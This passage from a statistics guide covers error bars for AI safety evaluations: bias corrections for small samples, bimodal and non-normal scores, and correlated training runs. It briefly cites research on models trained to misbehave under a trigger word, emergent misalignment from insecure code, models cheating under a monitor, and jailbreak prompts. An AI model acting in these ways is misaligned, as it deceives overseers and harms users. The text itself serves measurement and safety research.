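The guide leaves out c4 because laboratories combine independent uncertainties from several sources by adding variances, and s² is already right on average. Dividing each s by c4 would make the total variance 27 percent too large for samples of three and 57 percent too large for samples of two. A safety team does the same sum when it works out the standard error of the difference between two models:

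√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The variances under the root should be the uncorrected ones.

In 2014 the committee responsible for the guide circulated a draft that would have replaced s/√n with a larger figure. The proposal came from a Bayesian analysis that assumes nothing beforehand about the mean or the variance. After the data are in, the remaining belief about μ follows a t-distribution centred on x̄ and scaled by s/√n. A t-distribution with k degrees of freedom has a variance of k/(k − 2), and k is n − 1, so its standard deviation is

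√((n − 1)/(n − 3)) × s/√n

In the worked example, the factor is √2, which raises the standard error from 1.82 to 2.57 points. Dividing by c4 would raise it only to 1.93.

The table lists the factor by which each approach multiplies s/√n. The last column gives the factor that makes a bar of ±1.96 standard errors equal to a 95 percent t-interval.

| n | 1/c4 | Bayesian factor | Needed for 95 percent coverage |
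|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | none | 6.48 |
| 3 | 1.13 | none | 2.20 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

With four or more runs, the Bayesian factor is close to the one needed for correct coverage, so readers could still treat two standard errors as roughly a 95 percent interval. Neither s/√n nor the c4 version has this advantage, because they don't account for the noise in s.

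With two or three measurements, however, the variance of the t-distribution is infinite and the formula gives no answer. Carobbi, in *An informed type A evaluation of standard uncertainty*, considers this unacceptable in a compulsory method, since some laboratories can't avoid such small samples, for example when each test destroys an item. Many safety evaluations would have the same problem, because they use only two or three seeds. A 95 percent t-interval can still be calculated for these samples, because 95 percent of the distribution lies within finite limits even though it has no finite standard deviation.

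A second objection is that the analysis assumes total ignorance of σ, but laboratories rarely know nothing about it. Carobbi proposes pooling the new variance with one from earlier measurements, as in the example above, and then applying the Bayesian factor with the larger number of degrees of freedom. The method works even for a single new measurement if the earlier data have at least three degrees of freedom. A team that can train a large model only once could in principle use it, but would need earlier runs with a similar σ, and runs of a smaller model may not vary by the same amount.

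The draft was poorly received. According to Carobbi, the working group was still debating small samples at a workshop in Paris at the end of 2019, and had apparently found no way to reconcile the guide with its own supplement, which already uses the Bayesian analysis. Pernot and Berthet's simulation addressed this dispute.

The argument has recently moved to the definition of uncertainty itself. The guide defines it as a parameter that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the thing measured. A 2023 introduction to the guide describes it instead as the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring. In *What is measurement uncertainty?* (2025), Mari, Brown and colleagues object to this change, which is under consideration for the next edition of the official vocabulary of measurement. They all belong to the working group for that vocabulary but write in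 a personal capacity.

The choice of definition matters for small samples. A standard deviation such as s/√n fits the older definition, while the Bayesian t-distribution is meant to describe doubt about a true value. In February 2026 Křen was still using the 2008 edition of the guide, in which the standard uncertainty of a mean is s/√n, and was proposing formulas for a future update.

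## Scores that are not normally distributed

The values of c4 and the exact coverage of the t-interval assume normal scores. For other distributions, dividing by c4 undercorrects or overcorrects the bias in s. The error is modest when scores form a single smooth peak. It can be very large when most training runs produce a well-behaved model and a few produce a badly behaved one, a pattern a safety team would want to detect.

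### Why no single constant works

With two runs, s is the gap between the scores divided by √2, so

E[s]/σ = E|X₁ − X₂| / (σ√2)

and the bias depends only on how large the average gap is compared with σ. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/3 and σ is 1/√12. The exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones, has an average gap equal to σ.

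| Distribution | Average gap | σ | E[s]/σ | Average error after dividing by c4(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (0 to 1) | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.816 | +2.3% |
| Normal (σ = 1) | 1.128 | 1 | 0.798 | 0 |
| Laplace (scale 1) | 1.5 | 1.414 | 0.750 | −6.0% |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | −11.4% |

With two runs, the uniform distribution has the highest possible ratio of expected sample standard deviation to true standard deviation σ. The average gap between two scores is four times the covariance between a score and its rank in the distribution, where rank runs evenly from 0 to 1. Rank has a standard deviation of 1/√12, so the covariance cannot exceed σ/√12. The sample standard deviation of two runs is their gap divided by √2, so the ratio cannot exceed 4/√24, or 0.816. Dividing by c4(2) therefore overestimates σ by at most 2.3 percent on average.

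With two runs, the ratio of the expected sample standard deviation to σ can be arbitrarily close to 0. Suppose each trained model scores 1 if it has acquired a bad behaviour and 0 if it hasn't, and a share p of seeds leads to the behaviour. Two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and their sample standard deviation is 1/√2 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Since σ is √(p(1 − p)), the ratio is √(2p(1 − p)), which is 0.707 when p is 0.5, 0.424 when p is 0.1 and 0.141 when p is 0.01. A constant that removed the bias for one value of p would leave a large bias for another.

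When each run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, no estimator of σ based on a fixed number of runs is unbiased for every p. The probability of any particular sequence of zeros and ones is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s, so the average of any estimate computed from n runs is a polynomial in p. The true standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), is not a polynomial, so the two cannot be equal for every p.

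### Adjusting for kurtosis

When the shape of the distribution is known and not too extreme, an approximate correction is possible. Write s² as σ²(1 + δ), where δ is the relative error in the variance and averages zero. For small δ,

√(1 + δ) ≈ 1 + δ/2 − δ²/8

and averaging both sides gives

E[s] ≈ σ(1 − Var(δ)/8)

To find Var(δ), note that s² is also the average of ½(xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of runs. Let γ be the excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a score's distance from the mean, divided by σ⁴, minus 3. Each pair's term then has a variance of σ⁴(γ + 4)/2. Two pairs with one run in common have a covariance of σ⁴(γ + 2)/4, and pairs with no run in common have none. Each pair overlaps with 2(n − 2) others, and adding everything up gives

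Var(δ) = 2/(n − 1) + γ/n

so that

E[s] ≈ σ(1 − 1/(4(n − 1)) − γ/(8n))

When γ is zero, the formula reduces to the usual approximation for c4. The bias increases with γ. At five runs, each unit increase in γ lowers the ratio by 0.025, and the formula gives 0.968 for uniform scores (γ = −1.2), 0.863 for Laplace scores (γ = 3) and 0.788 for exponential scores (γ = 6).

The approximation fails when δ is often large, which happens with very few runs or a large γ. With two runs, it gives 0.375 for exponential scores, about half the exact value of 0.707. For the yes-or-no behaviour, γ is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which grows without limit as the behaviour becomes rarer. With five runs and p below about 0.024, the formula gives a negative average for s, which is impossible. The formula cannot be used if γ is infinite.

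The formula also needs a value for γ, which can't be estimated reliably from a handful of runs. The obvious estimate replaces the averages in the definition with averages over the sample. With two runs it equals −2 and with three runs it equals −1.5, whatever the scores are. With five runs it cannot exceed 0.25, even though the true value is 3 for a Laplace distribution and 6 for an exponential one. Kurtosis depends mostly on rare extreme scores, which five runs will usually miss.

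Software can adjust the estimate of excess kurtosis for small samples, but the adjustment mainly shows how little information such samples contain. For the worked example (12, 15, 9, 14 and 20 percent), the simple estimate, SciPy's default, is −0.78, while the adjusted estimate, used by Excel and pandas, is +0.90. With these estimates, the formula corrects the standard deviation from 4.06 to 4.25 and 4.44 respectively, compared with 4.32 using c4.

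### A behaviour that some models acquire and others don't

Consider the yes-or-no behaviour again, this time with five training seeds and a behaviour that one seed in ten produces. The true standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. If k of the five models have the behaviour, then s² = k(5 − k)/20, so s can take only three values:

| Models with the behaviour | s | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0 | 59.0% |
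| 1 or 4 | 0.447 | 32.9% |
| 2 or 3 | 0.548 | 8.1% |

The average of s is 0.191, or 0.638σ, compared with 0.940σ for normal scores. Dividing by c4 raises the average only to 0.678σ.

A larger multiplier of 1.57 would correct the average of s, but it would make every nonzero estimate impossibly large. In 59 percent of samples all five models agree, so s is zero and stays zero when multiplied. In the other 41 percent, s is already well above the true 0.3, and the multiplier would raise 0.447 to 0.70 and 0.548 to 0.86. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a true standard deviation above 0.5.

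| Share of seeds with the behaviour | E[s]/σ | After dividing by c4 | Kurtosis formula | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.221 | 0.235 | −1.44 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.638 | 0.678 | 0.810 | 59% |
| 20% | 0.816 | 0.868 | 0.931 | 33% |
| 30% | 0.906 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.964 | 1.026 | 0.988 | 6% |

c4 overcorrects by 2.6 percent when half the seeds produce the behaviour, and it undercorrects when fewer than about 37 percent do. Kurtosis alone doesn't determine the bias. In the row for 20 percent, for example, γ is only 0.25, close to the normal distribution's zero, but the distribution is lopsided and s is 18 percent too low.

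The result is much the same when scores are not exactly 0 or 1, as they usually are not in real evaluations. Suppose one seed in ten produces a bad model, with an unsafe rate of around 90 percent, and the rest produce good models, with rates of around 2 percent. The true standard deviation is then about 26 points. In 59 percent of five-seed samples, all the models are good, and s measures only the small differences among them. If s is 1 point, dividing by c4 raises it to 1.06.

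### Do real training runs look like this?

The results of some recent misalignment studies would fit two clusters. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to confine bad behaviour to a context marked by an invented word. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing such a context, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for giving dangerous advice when its instructions included the word. They measured how often the model behaved badly without the word.

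Seeds of the same model could start to misbehave several hundred training steps apart, and some never did within the 2,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the averages in their main charts hide this, because each mean is "an average over runs sitting at different points of the same transition". The bad behaviour stayed confined in every seed for only one set of documents.

Stopping every run at the same step can split the scores into two clusters even when the runs differ only in timing. If every run eventually makes the same jump in score but at a different step, σ depends heavily on when training stops. It is small before any run has jumped, large while only some have, and small again once all have.

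Another of their tests told the model that it was *not* in the special context, and the results differed across three seeds. One model misbehaved on both sets of questions, one kept giving risky advice but misbehaved less on the other set, and one misbehaved less on both. But other runs in the study were also rewarded for following formatting instructions. That skill improved steadily in every run, and the team considers its mean score representative. The shape of the distribution can therefore depend on what a test measures as well as on how the models were trained.

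*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated situations. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models separately on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds. Each trained model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the difference in alignment scores between the insecure-code model and its secure-code counterpart. It was statistically significant on both seeds for two models, on one seed for three, and on neither for the other seven.

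| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | s | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 0.96 | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.13 | Both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 0.76 | Seed 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | 0.67 | Seed 200 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.47 | Seed 200 |

The numbers in the last three rows would fit a single broad peak as well as they would fit models that sometimes acquire the behaviour and sometimes don't. A significance test turns any continuous quantity into a yes or a no, so Llama's 0.99 counts as no effect and Qwen3-235B's 1.02 counts as an effect. The largest gap between seeds is DeepSeek-V3.1's, even though the study classes that model as consistent.

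Two or three seeds are too few to establish the shape of a distribution. If one of two seeds shows a behaviour, a 95 percent interval for the share of seeds that would show it runs from about 10 to 90 percent.

Studies of ordinary abilities have used many more seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and retrained it with 80 seeds. The training data mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 10 percent of the data were exam questions, the models split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored 25 percent (the level expected from guessing) or more. The split also appeared in a continuous measure of error, and a test for more than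 one peak gave p < 0.001, so the split did not come merely from marking answers right or wrong.

The split appeared only near the threshold for learning the format. With 5 percent exam questions, most models scored near zero, and with more than 20 percent, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or better. Scores from models three times the size formed one group at 10 percent. So c4 could be about right for one training recipe and badly wrong for a slightly different one.

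Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, offer an explanation for such jumps. They examined ten seeds at each of five model sizes. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the skill appeared abruptly, at a different point in training for each seed. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds at the two largest sizes did. The jump coincided with certain attention heads (the parts of a model that draw information from earlier text) learning which earlier text to use. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump gave it most of the skill. Because models mostly fail without the pattern and mostly succeed once they have it, few are likely to score in between.

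There is indirect evidence of a similar pattern in cheating rates. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve programming problems while penalising solutions that a monitor flagged as cheating, such as hard-coded answers. One comparison of two monitors used a moderate penalty and 16 seeds for each monitor. The 95 percent interval for the difference in the share of passing solutions that cheated ran from −36 to +18 points. An interval that wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 39 points between runs with the same monitor, if the two sets of runs vary equally and independently. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of 29, so many runs probably ended near one extreme or the other. With a penalty ten times as strong, nearly all cheating disappeared, and the interval shrank to between −7 and +2 points.

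### Averages over many prompts

Many evaluation scores are close to normal because they are averages over hundreds of prompts. If a model's responses to different prompts vary independently from seed to seed, the excess kurtosis of the average is the excess kurtosis for a single prompt divided by the number of prompts. For 440 prompts that each have a 10 percent chance of an unsafe response, this is 5.11/440, or about 0.01, so c4 is almost exactly right.

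Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested this independence by training a small image classifier 60,000 times on a standard dataset. If errors on the 10,000 test images were independent, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points. The observed figure was 0.149, and the whole distribution closely matched the prediction. The quarter of seeds that scored highest on one half of the test images did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

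Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) likewise found a single, slightly "pointy" peak in the scores from 500 seeds on the same dataset. If "pointy" means that γ is positive, the bias is a little larger than c4 corrects for.

Language-model results can also cluster in a single group. In the most extreme case from Fraser and colleagues, the five compliance rates ranged from 73 to 82 percent. With 440 requests, random variation in individual responses would produce a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, so five such scores would typically span 5 points or less. The 9-point range suggests some real difference between the models, but none stayed safe while the others became harmful.

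A model's responses to different prompts aren't independent if the seed changes its general disposition, because they then shift together. Adding prompts makes the estimate of each model's rate more precise. If the rates form two clusters, this makes the clusters easier to see but doesn't merge them into a normal distribution.

Jordan found the same limits in image and text classifiers. After only four passes through the training data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected if errors were independent. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-large, a language model known for unstable fine-tuning, the error rate had a standard deviation of 2.24 points. Nearly all of that came from real differences in quality between the resulting models. Models also differed more on test images unlike their training data. Safety researchers often fine-tune language models briefly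 and test them on unusual prompts, so they shouldn't assume that their scores behave like those of a fully trained image classifier.

### Rates near 0 or 100 percent

A symmetrical error bar can include impossible values when rates are close to 0 or 100 percent. Suppose five models have unsafe rates of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 percent. The mean is 1 percent and s is 1.73 points, so a bar of one standard deviation runs from −0.7 to 2.7 percent. Dividing s by c4 widens the range to between −0.8 and 2.8 percent, and a 95 percent t-interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2 percent. Cutting the bar off at zero makes the chart look more sensible but doesn't improve coverage, because the true rate can't be below zero.

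*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this problem for small sets of test questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. If each of N answers is right or wrong, this interval has zero width when all the answers are right or all are wrong, and it extends below zero when the share of right answers is less than 1/(1 + N/1.96²).

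The same arithmetic applies to training runs that each do or don't produce a behaviour. With five runs the threshold is 43 percent, so one or two positive results give an interval that extends below zero, and three or four give one that extends above 100 percent. Zero or five positive results give an interval of zero width. The usual method therefore gives no sensible interval for any possible result from five such runs.

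Bowyer and colleagues also measured coverage in 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95 percent confidence interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

### Resampling the runs

The jackknife and the bootstrap estimate the bias or uncertainty of a statistic from the data, without assuming a distribution. The jackknife recalculates s with each run left out in turn. If s̄ is the average of these n values, the corrected estimate is

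ns − (n − 1)s̄

In the worked example, leaving out each run in turn gives standard deviations of 4.51, 4.65, 3.40, 4.69 and 2.65, which average 3.98. The jackknife estimate is 5 × 4.06 − 4 × 3.98, or 4.39, slightly above the c4-corrected value of 4.32.

For five normal scores, the jackknife estimate of σ is 1.5 percent too high on average. For a behaviour that one seed in ten produces, it reduces the average shortfall from 36 to 15 percent, while c4 reduces it only to 32 percent. But it does this by estimating 0.64 when one of the five seeds produces the behaviour, although the true value is 0.3 and the maximum possible is 0.5. It still gives zero when all five seeds give the same result. When half of all seeds produce the behaviour, it overestimates σ by 9 percent. It also cannot be used with two runs, because it has to compute s with one run left out, and s is undefined for a single run.

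The bootstrap draws many new samples of n runs from the original n, with repeats allowed, and calculates the mean of each. A common 95 percent interval contains the middle 95 percent of these means. In the worked example, this interval runs from 11.0 to 17.4 percent, much narrower than the t-interval of 9.0 to 19.0 percent.

The bootstrap interval is too narrow because a resampled mean can never fall outside the range of the original scores. With three runs, one resample in 27, or 3.7 percent, draws the lowest score all three times, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. For any continuous symmetric distribution, that range contains the true mean 75 percent of the time. With five runs, coverage cannot exceed 94 percent. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap coverage was also too low for small sets of questions. If all the runs have the same score, the interval has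 zero width.

### Counting runs instead

If runs really do fall into two groups, a team can count how many are in each and estimate the share. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval includes every possible true share p that satisfies

|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The uncertainty is calculated from p itself, so it doesn't vanish when the observed share is zero. If none of five runs is positive, the condition becomes p ≤ 3.84/(5 + 3.84), and the interval is 0 to 43 percent. The Bayesian version starts by treating all shares as equally likely. After k positive runs out of n, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, guarantees at least 95 percent coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

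| 95 percent interval | None of five | One of five | Coverage when the true share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-interval | 0 to 0 | −36 to 76 | 41% |
| t-interval using s/c4 | 0 to 0 | −39 to 79 | 41% |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 60 | 40% |
| Wilson | 0 to 43 | 4 to 62 | 92% |
| Bayesian | 0.4 to 46 | 4 to 64 | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 52 | 0.5 to 72 | 99% |

The first three methods fail mainly because their intervals have zero width in the 59 percent of samples where no model has the behaviour. Five runs without the behaviour are still compatible with 40 percent of seeds producing it, which would give a standard deviation close to the largest possible for a yes-or-no score.

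Counting runs requires a cutoff score, which the team should choose before seeing the results. Zhao and colleagues used a cutoff of 20 percent accuracy in one experiment and reported both the share of runs above it and the average score of those runs. When scores form two clusters, these two figures describe them far better than an overall mean and standard deviation. But the scores in the worked example have no obvious gap between them, and recording only whether each one passes a cutoff would discard most of the information.

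Modeling the rates directly avoids the cutoff. For questions that come in related groups, Bowyer and colleagues assume that each group's success rate follows a beta distribution with mean θ and a parameter d that controls the spread. If we treat each training run as a group, the standard deviation between runs is √(θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1)). A large d puts every run's rate near θ, while a d close to zero puts nearly all of them near 0 or 100 percent. This approach cannot produce rates below 0 or above 100 percent, and it separates chance in the responses from real differences between runs. With five runs, however, the estimate of d will depend heavily on the prior.

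Plotting every run requires no assumptions and shows clusters, outliers and late jumps. It also makes exclusions visible. O'Brien and colleagues left two runs of one baseline out of their charts, one because its instruction-following had collapsed and the other because it was only half evaluated, and they disclosed both. In a sample of three or four, removing a collapsed run can reduce s by far more than c4 would raise it. But no plot can show a behaviour that none of the runs acquired. If one seed in ten produces a behaviour, a team needs 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

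## Runs that are not independent

A team would typically fine-tune all five models in the worked example from one pretrained model, test them on the same requests, and use the same judge (the program or person that labels each response as safe or unsafe). The sample standard deviation depends only on differences between runs, so it does not measure the effect of anything the runs share. Whether this matters depends on what the team wants to claim.

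### Narrow and wide claims

A narrow claim might be that a recipe gives an average unsafe rate of 14 percent when it is applied to one pretrained model and tested on one set of requests. Statisticians call this a conditional claim because it holds the pretrained model, the requests and the judge fixed. Only the seeds need to vary, so five seeds give five independent scores.

A wider claim might be that the recipe averages 14 percent on requests of this kind, or with pretrained models like this one. All five runs used the same requests and the same pretrained model, and changing either would have changed the result. An error bar based on the five scores therefore omits a source of variance that matters for the wider claim.

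*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's "benchmark accuracy", its performance on the questions in a test, from its "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a longer error bar. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, points out that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set.

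### The shared part and the run part

To see how much variance an error bar can miss, write the score of run i as

xᵢ = μ + a + bᵢ

Here μ is the average over everything the claim covers. The shared part a is the same in every run of the set and could reflect, for example, that this pretrained model is less safe than most. The run part bᵢ differs from run to run. Assume all the parts are independent and normal with mean zero, a and bᵢ have a combined variance of σ², and a accounts for a fraction ρ of that variance. The correlation between any two runs in the set is then ρ.

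Subtracting the sample mean removes a, because it is in every score and therefore also in the mean:

xᵢ − x̄ = bᵢ − b̄

So s is the sample standard deviation of n independent normal values whose true standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ), and

E[s] = c4(n) σ√(1 − ρ)

Dividing by c4 still exactly corrects the estimate of the run part's standard deviation, σ√(1 − ρ). That is the right target for a narrow claim. For a wide claim the target is σ, and the corrected estimate is still too low by a factor of √(1 − ρ). This shortfall equals the one that dividing by c4 removes when ρ = 1 − c4², which is 0.36 for two runs, 0.21 for three, 0.12 for five and 0.05 for ten.

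The effect on the standard error is larger. Averaging n runs shrinks the run part but not the shared part, so the true variance of the mean is

Var(x̄) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

whereas s²/n averages only (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Dividing one by the other and taking the square root gives the factor by which the true standard error exceeds the estimated one:

√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ)]

For five runs:

| ρ | Average of s/c4, as a share of σ | True standard error divided by the estimated one | Coverage of a 95 percent t-interval |
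|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.77 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.45 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 4.58 | 42% |

If the correlation ρ between runs is 0.3, the standard error in the worked example should be 3.2 points instead of 1.82. Dividing by c4 raises the 1.82 only to 1.93. Applying the same correction to the t-interval would raise its coverage only from 81 to 83 percent.

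Adding runs widens the gap between the estimated and true standard errors. At ρ = 0.3, the true standard error is 1.5 times the estimated one with three runs and 2.3 times with ten, because the estimate keeps shrinking while the true value cannot fall below σ√ρ. The mean of n correlated runs is as precise as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At the same ρ, five runs are equivalent to 2.3 independent runs, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than 3.3.

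A team can't estimate ρ from a single set of runs, however many runs the set contains. If the pretrained model they share adds five points to every score, the data look the same as they would if μ were five points higher. To measure the shared part, the team needs several pretrained models, several samples of prompts, or several judges.

Correlation can also depend on the order of the runs, for example when a team scores successive checkpoints of one training run or uses a server that drifts over time. If rₖ is the correlation between scores k places apart, then

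E[s²] = σ²[1 − (2/(n − 1)) Σ(1 − k/n)rₖ]

with k running from 1 to n − 1. When every rₖ equals ρ, this reduces to (1 − ρ)σ². If the correlation between neighbours is 0.3 and each further step multiplies it by 0.3 again, five scores give an s² that is 15 percent too low on average, and the true standard error is 1.4 times the estimated one.

### Several runs from one pretrained model

In machine learning, Bouthillier and colleagues derived the same formula for the variance of the mean in 2021 and measured the effect of this dependence. Their ideal experiment varied everything between runs, including the data split and the search for good training settings. They compared it with experiments that fixed some of these choices to save compute. They describe varying only the initial weights as the predominant practice. Even on the most favourable task, 100 such runs estimated the mean only as precisely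 as two independent runs, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5 by the formula above.

Varying everything except the search for settings was much better, equivalent to between two and 100 independent runs depending on the task. A hundred runs done this way took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal. Varying more things between runs usually makes s larger, but it is still an improvement because variance that the runs would have shared becomes variance between them, which averaging can reduce and s can measure.

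Recent evidence on safety scores supports the same conclusion. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 collections of pretraining data. For each collection, they took three models with a billion parameters each, pretrained with different seeds. They then ran the same safety training twice from each pretrained model, using two further seeds, to produce 150 models in total. Each of these models gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals.

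They then split the variance in how often the models failed to refuse:

| Source | Share of variance | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12 to 70% |
| Pretraining run, given the data | 32% | 16 to 59% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 11 to 37% |

A team that repeats only the safety training of one pretrained model measures only the variation in the last row. If the team's claim covers other pretraining runs on the same data, ρ is 32/(32 + 19), or 0.63, and with five seeds the true standard error is 3.1 times the estimated one. If the claim also covers other data, ρ is 0.81 and the factor is 4.7. These figures are only a rough guide to larger systems, because the intervals are wide and the models are small.

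Spreading runs over several pretrained models reduces the standard error far more than repeating safety training on one. The estimated average for a given set of pretraining data had a standard error of 3.44 points with a single model, and 1.99 with three pretrained models and one safety-training seed each. If the shares in the table apply, three safety-training seeds on one pretrained model would only reduce the standard error to about 3.0.

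The pretraining run mattered even more for *which* prompts worked. Chang and colleagues correlated the models' failure rates prompt by prompt. The average correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models from runs on different data. These correlations are separate from ρ, which concerns overall scores.

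They also pretrained one model twice more with its original seed and identical starting weights. After safety training, models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to that for a shared run. Small differences in how graphics chips carry out arithmetic apparently made training diverge. The dependence therefore comes from sharing a trained model rather than a seed number.

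The same judge scored all 150 models, and its errors were larger than any of these differences. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8 percent, which Chang and colleagues adjusted to 27.8 percent after checking the labels. Because this 25-point error affects every run, the standard deviation across seeds can't reveal it, but checking a sample of labels by hand can.

### The choice of prompts

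Test prompts are also a shared source of error across runs when a claim extends to similar prompts outside the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions. A team can then calculate the standard error from the spread across questions in a single run.

If one trained model answers N prompts n times each, the variance of its average score is

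(B + W/n)/N

where B is the variance of the prompts' underlying unsafe rates and W is the average variance among repeated answers to the same prompt. Repeating the test reduces only the second term. The standard deviation across the n repeats also measures only W, so this is the shared-part model again, with ρ = B/(B + W).

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen et al., 2026) measured both terms for code generation. Sixteen models answered 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two versions of the instructions, and an official judging system marked all 15,840 answers. For the median model, ρ was 0.744. An error bar based on the standard deviation across five runs would therefore need to be 3.9 times as long to support a claim about new problems.

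A common alternative is to pool the 99 × 5 = 495 answers as if they were independent. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting interval was about half the proper width for claims about new problems, because five answers to one problem contain much less information than one answer to each of five problems. For claims about these 99 problems, it was about twice the proper width, because pooling counts fixed differences in difficulty between problems as random variation. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking could have been in either order.

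Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent at most. About 80 percent of the problems gave the same result in all five runs, so there was little randomness for repetition to average out. In Miller's hypothetical example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, repetition can remove two thirds of the variance, but it could remove only a quarter for the median model in the coding study. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and expect repetition to help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty.

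The best number of repeats also depends on how much more a new problem costs than a new answer. In this study, five repeats would be the best use of a budget if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as one answer. Zhou and colleagues recommend using two or three repeats to estimate the two variances and spending the rest of the budget on more problems.

Safety teams often vary the training seed as well as sampling answers, and they can combine both sources of variation in one standard error. Suppose the five models in the worked example each answered the same 200 requests once, and the share of models that responded unsafely to each request has a standard deviation of 28 points across the requests. The choice of seeds contributes 4.06²/5 = 3.3 to the variance of the mean, and the choice of requests contributes 28²/200 = 3.9. Both figures include the chance variation in individual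 answers, about 0.5 here, so their sum counts it twice. Subtracting it once leaves 6.7, and the standard error is √6.7, or 2.6 points.

The original 1.82 points is still correct for these 200 requests. For requests of this kind in general, the standard error is 2.6 points, and adding more seeds could not reduce it below about 1.8.

### Clusters, resampling and hierarchical models

The calculation above assumes that the requests are independent. Jailbreak tests often break this assumption by reusing material. Chang and colleagues' study included 1,212 prompts that each combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. A model that is vulnerable to one template will probably fail on many of the prompts that use it.

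Clustered standard errors allow for this. For each cluster, such as all the prompts with the same template, add up the deviations from the overall mean. Then square these totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by N:

standard error = (1/N) √[ Σ over clusters (Σ within cluster (score − mean))² ]

If deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, they add up before the sum is squared, which makes the standard error larger. If they are unrelated, the result is close to that of the ordinary formula. On Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 for a reading test with several questions per passage, by 1.88 for mathematics problems translated into several languages, and by 1.10 for another reading test. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations.

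The small-sample problem returns when there are few clusters, because the number of clusters takes the place of n. A test built from six templates provides about as much information on how templates vary as six runs provide on how seeds vary. The usual remedy is a t multiplier with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. If prompts share both templates and requests, the analysis also needs to cluster by both.

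A team can also bootstrap the prompts instead of the runs, keeping every answer to each prompt it draws. It computes the mean of each resample, and the standard deviation of these means is the standard error. If the prompts are clustered, the team resamples whole clusters. This works well with hundreds of prompts. But resampling only five training runs makes their contribution to the standard error 11 percent too small, the same error as dividing by n instead of n − 1.

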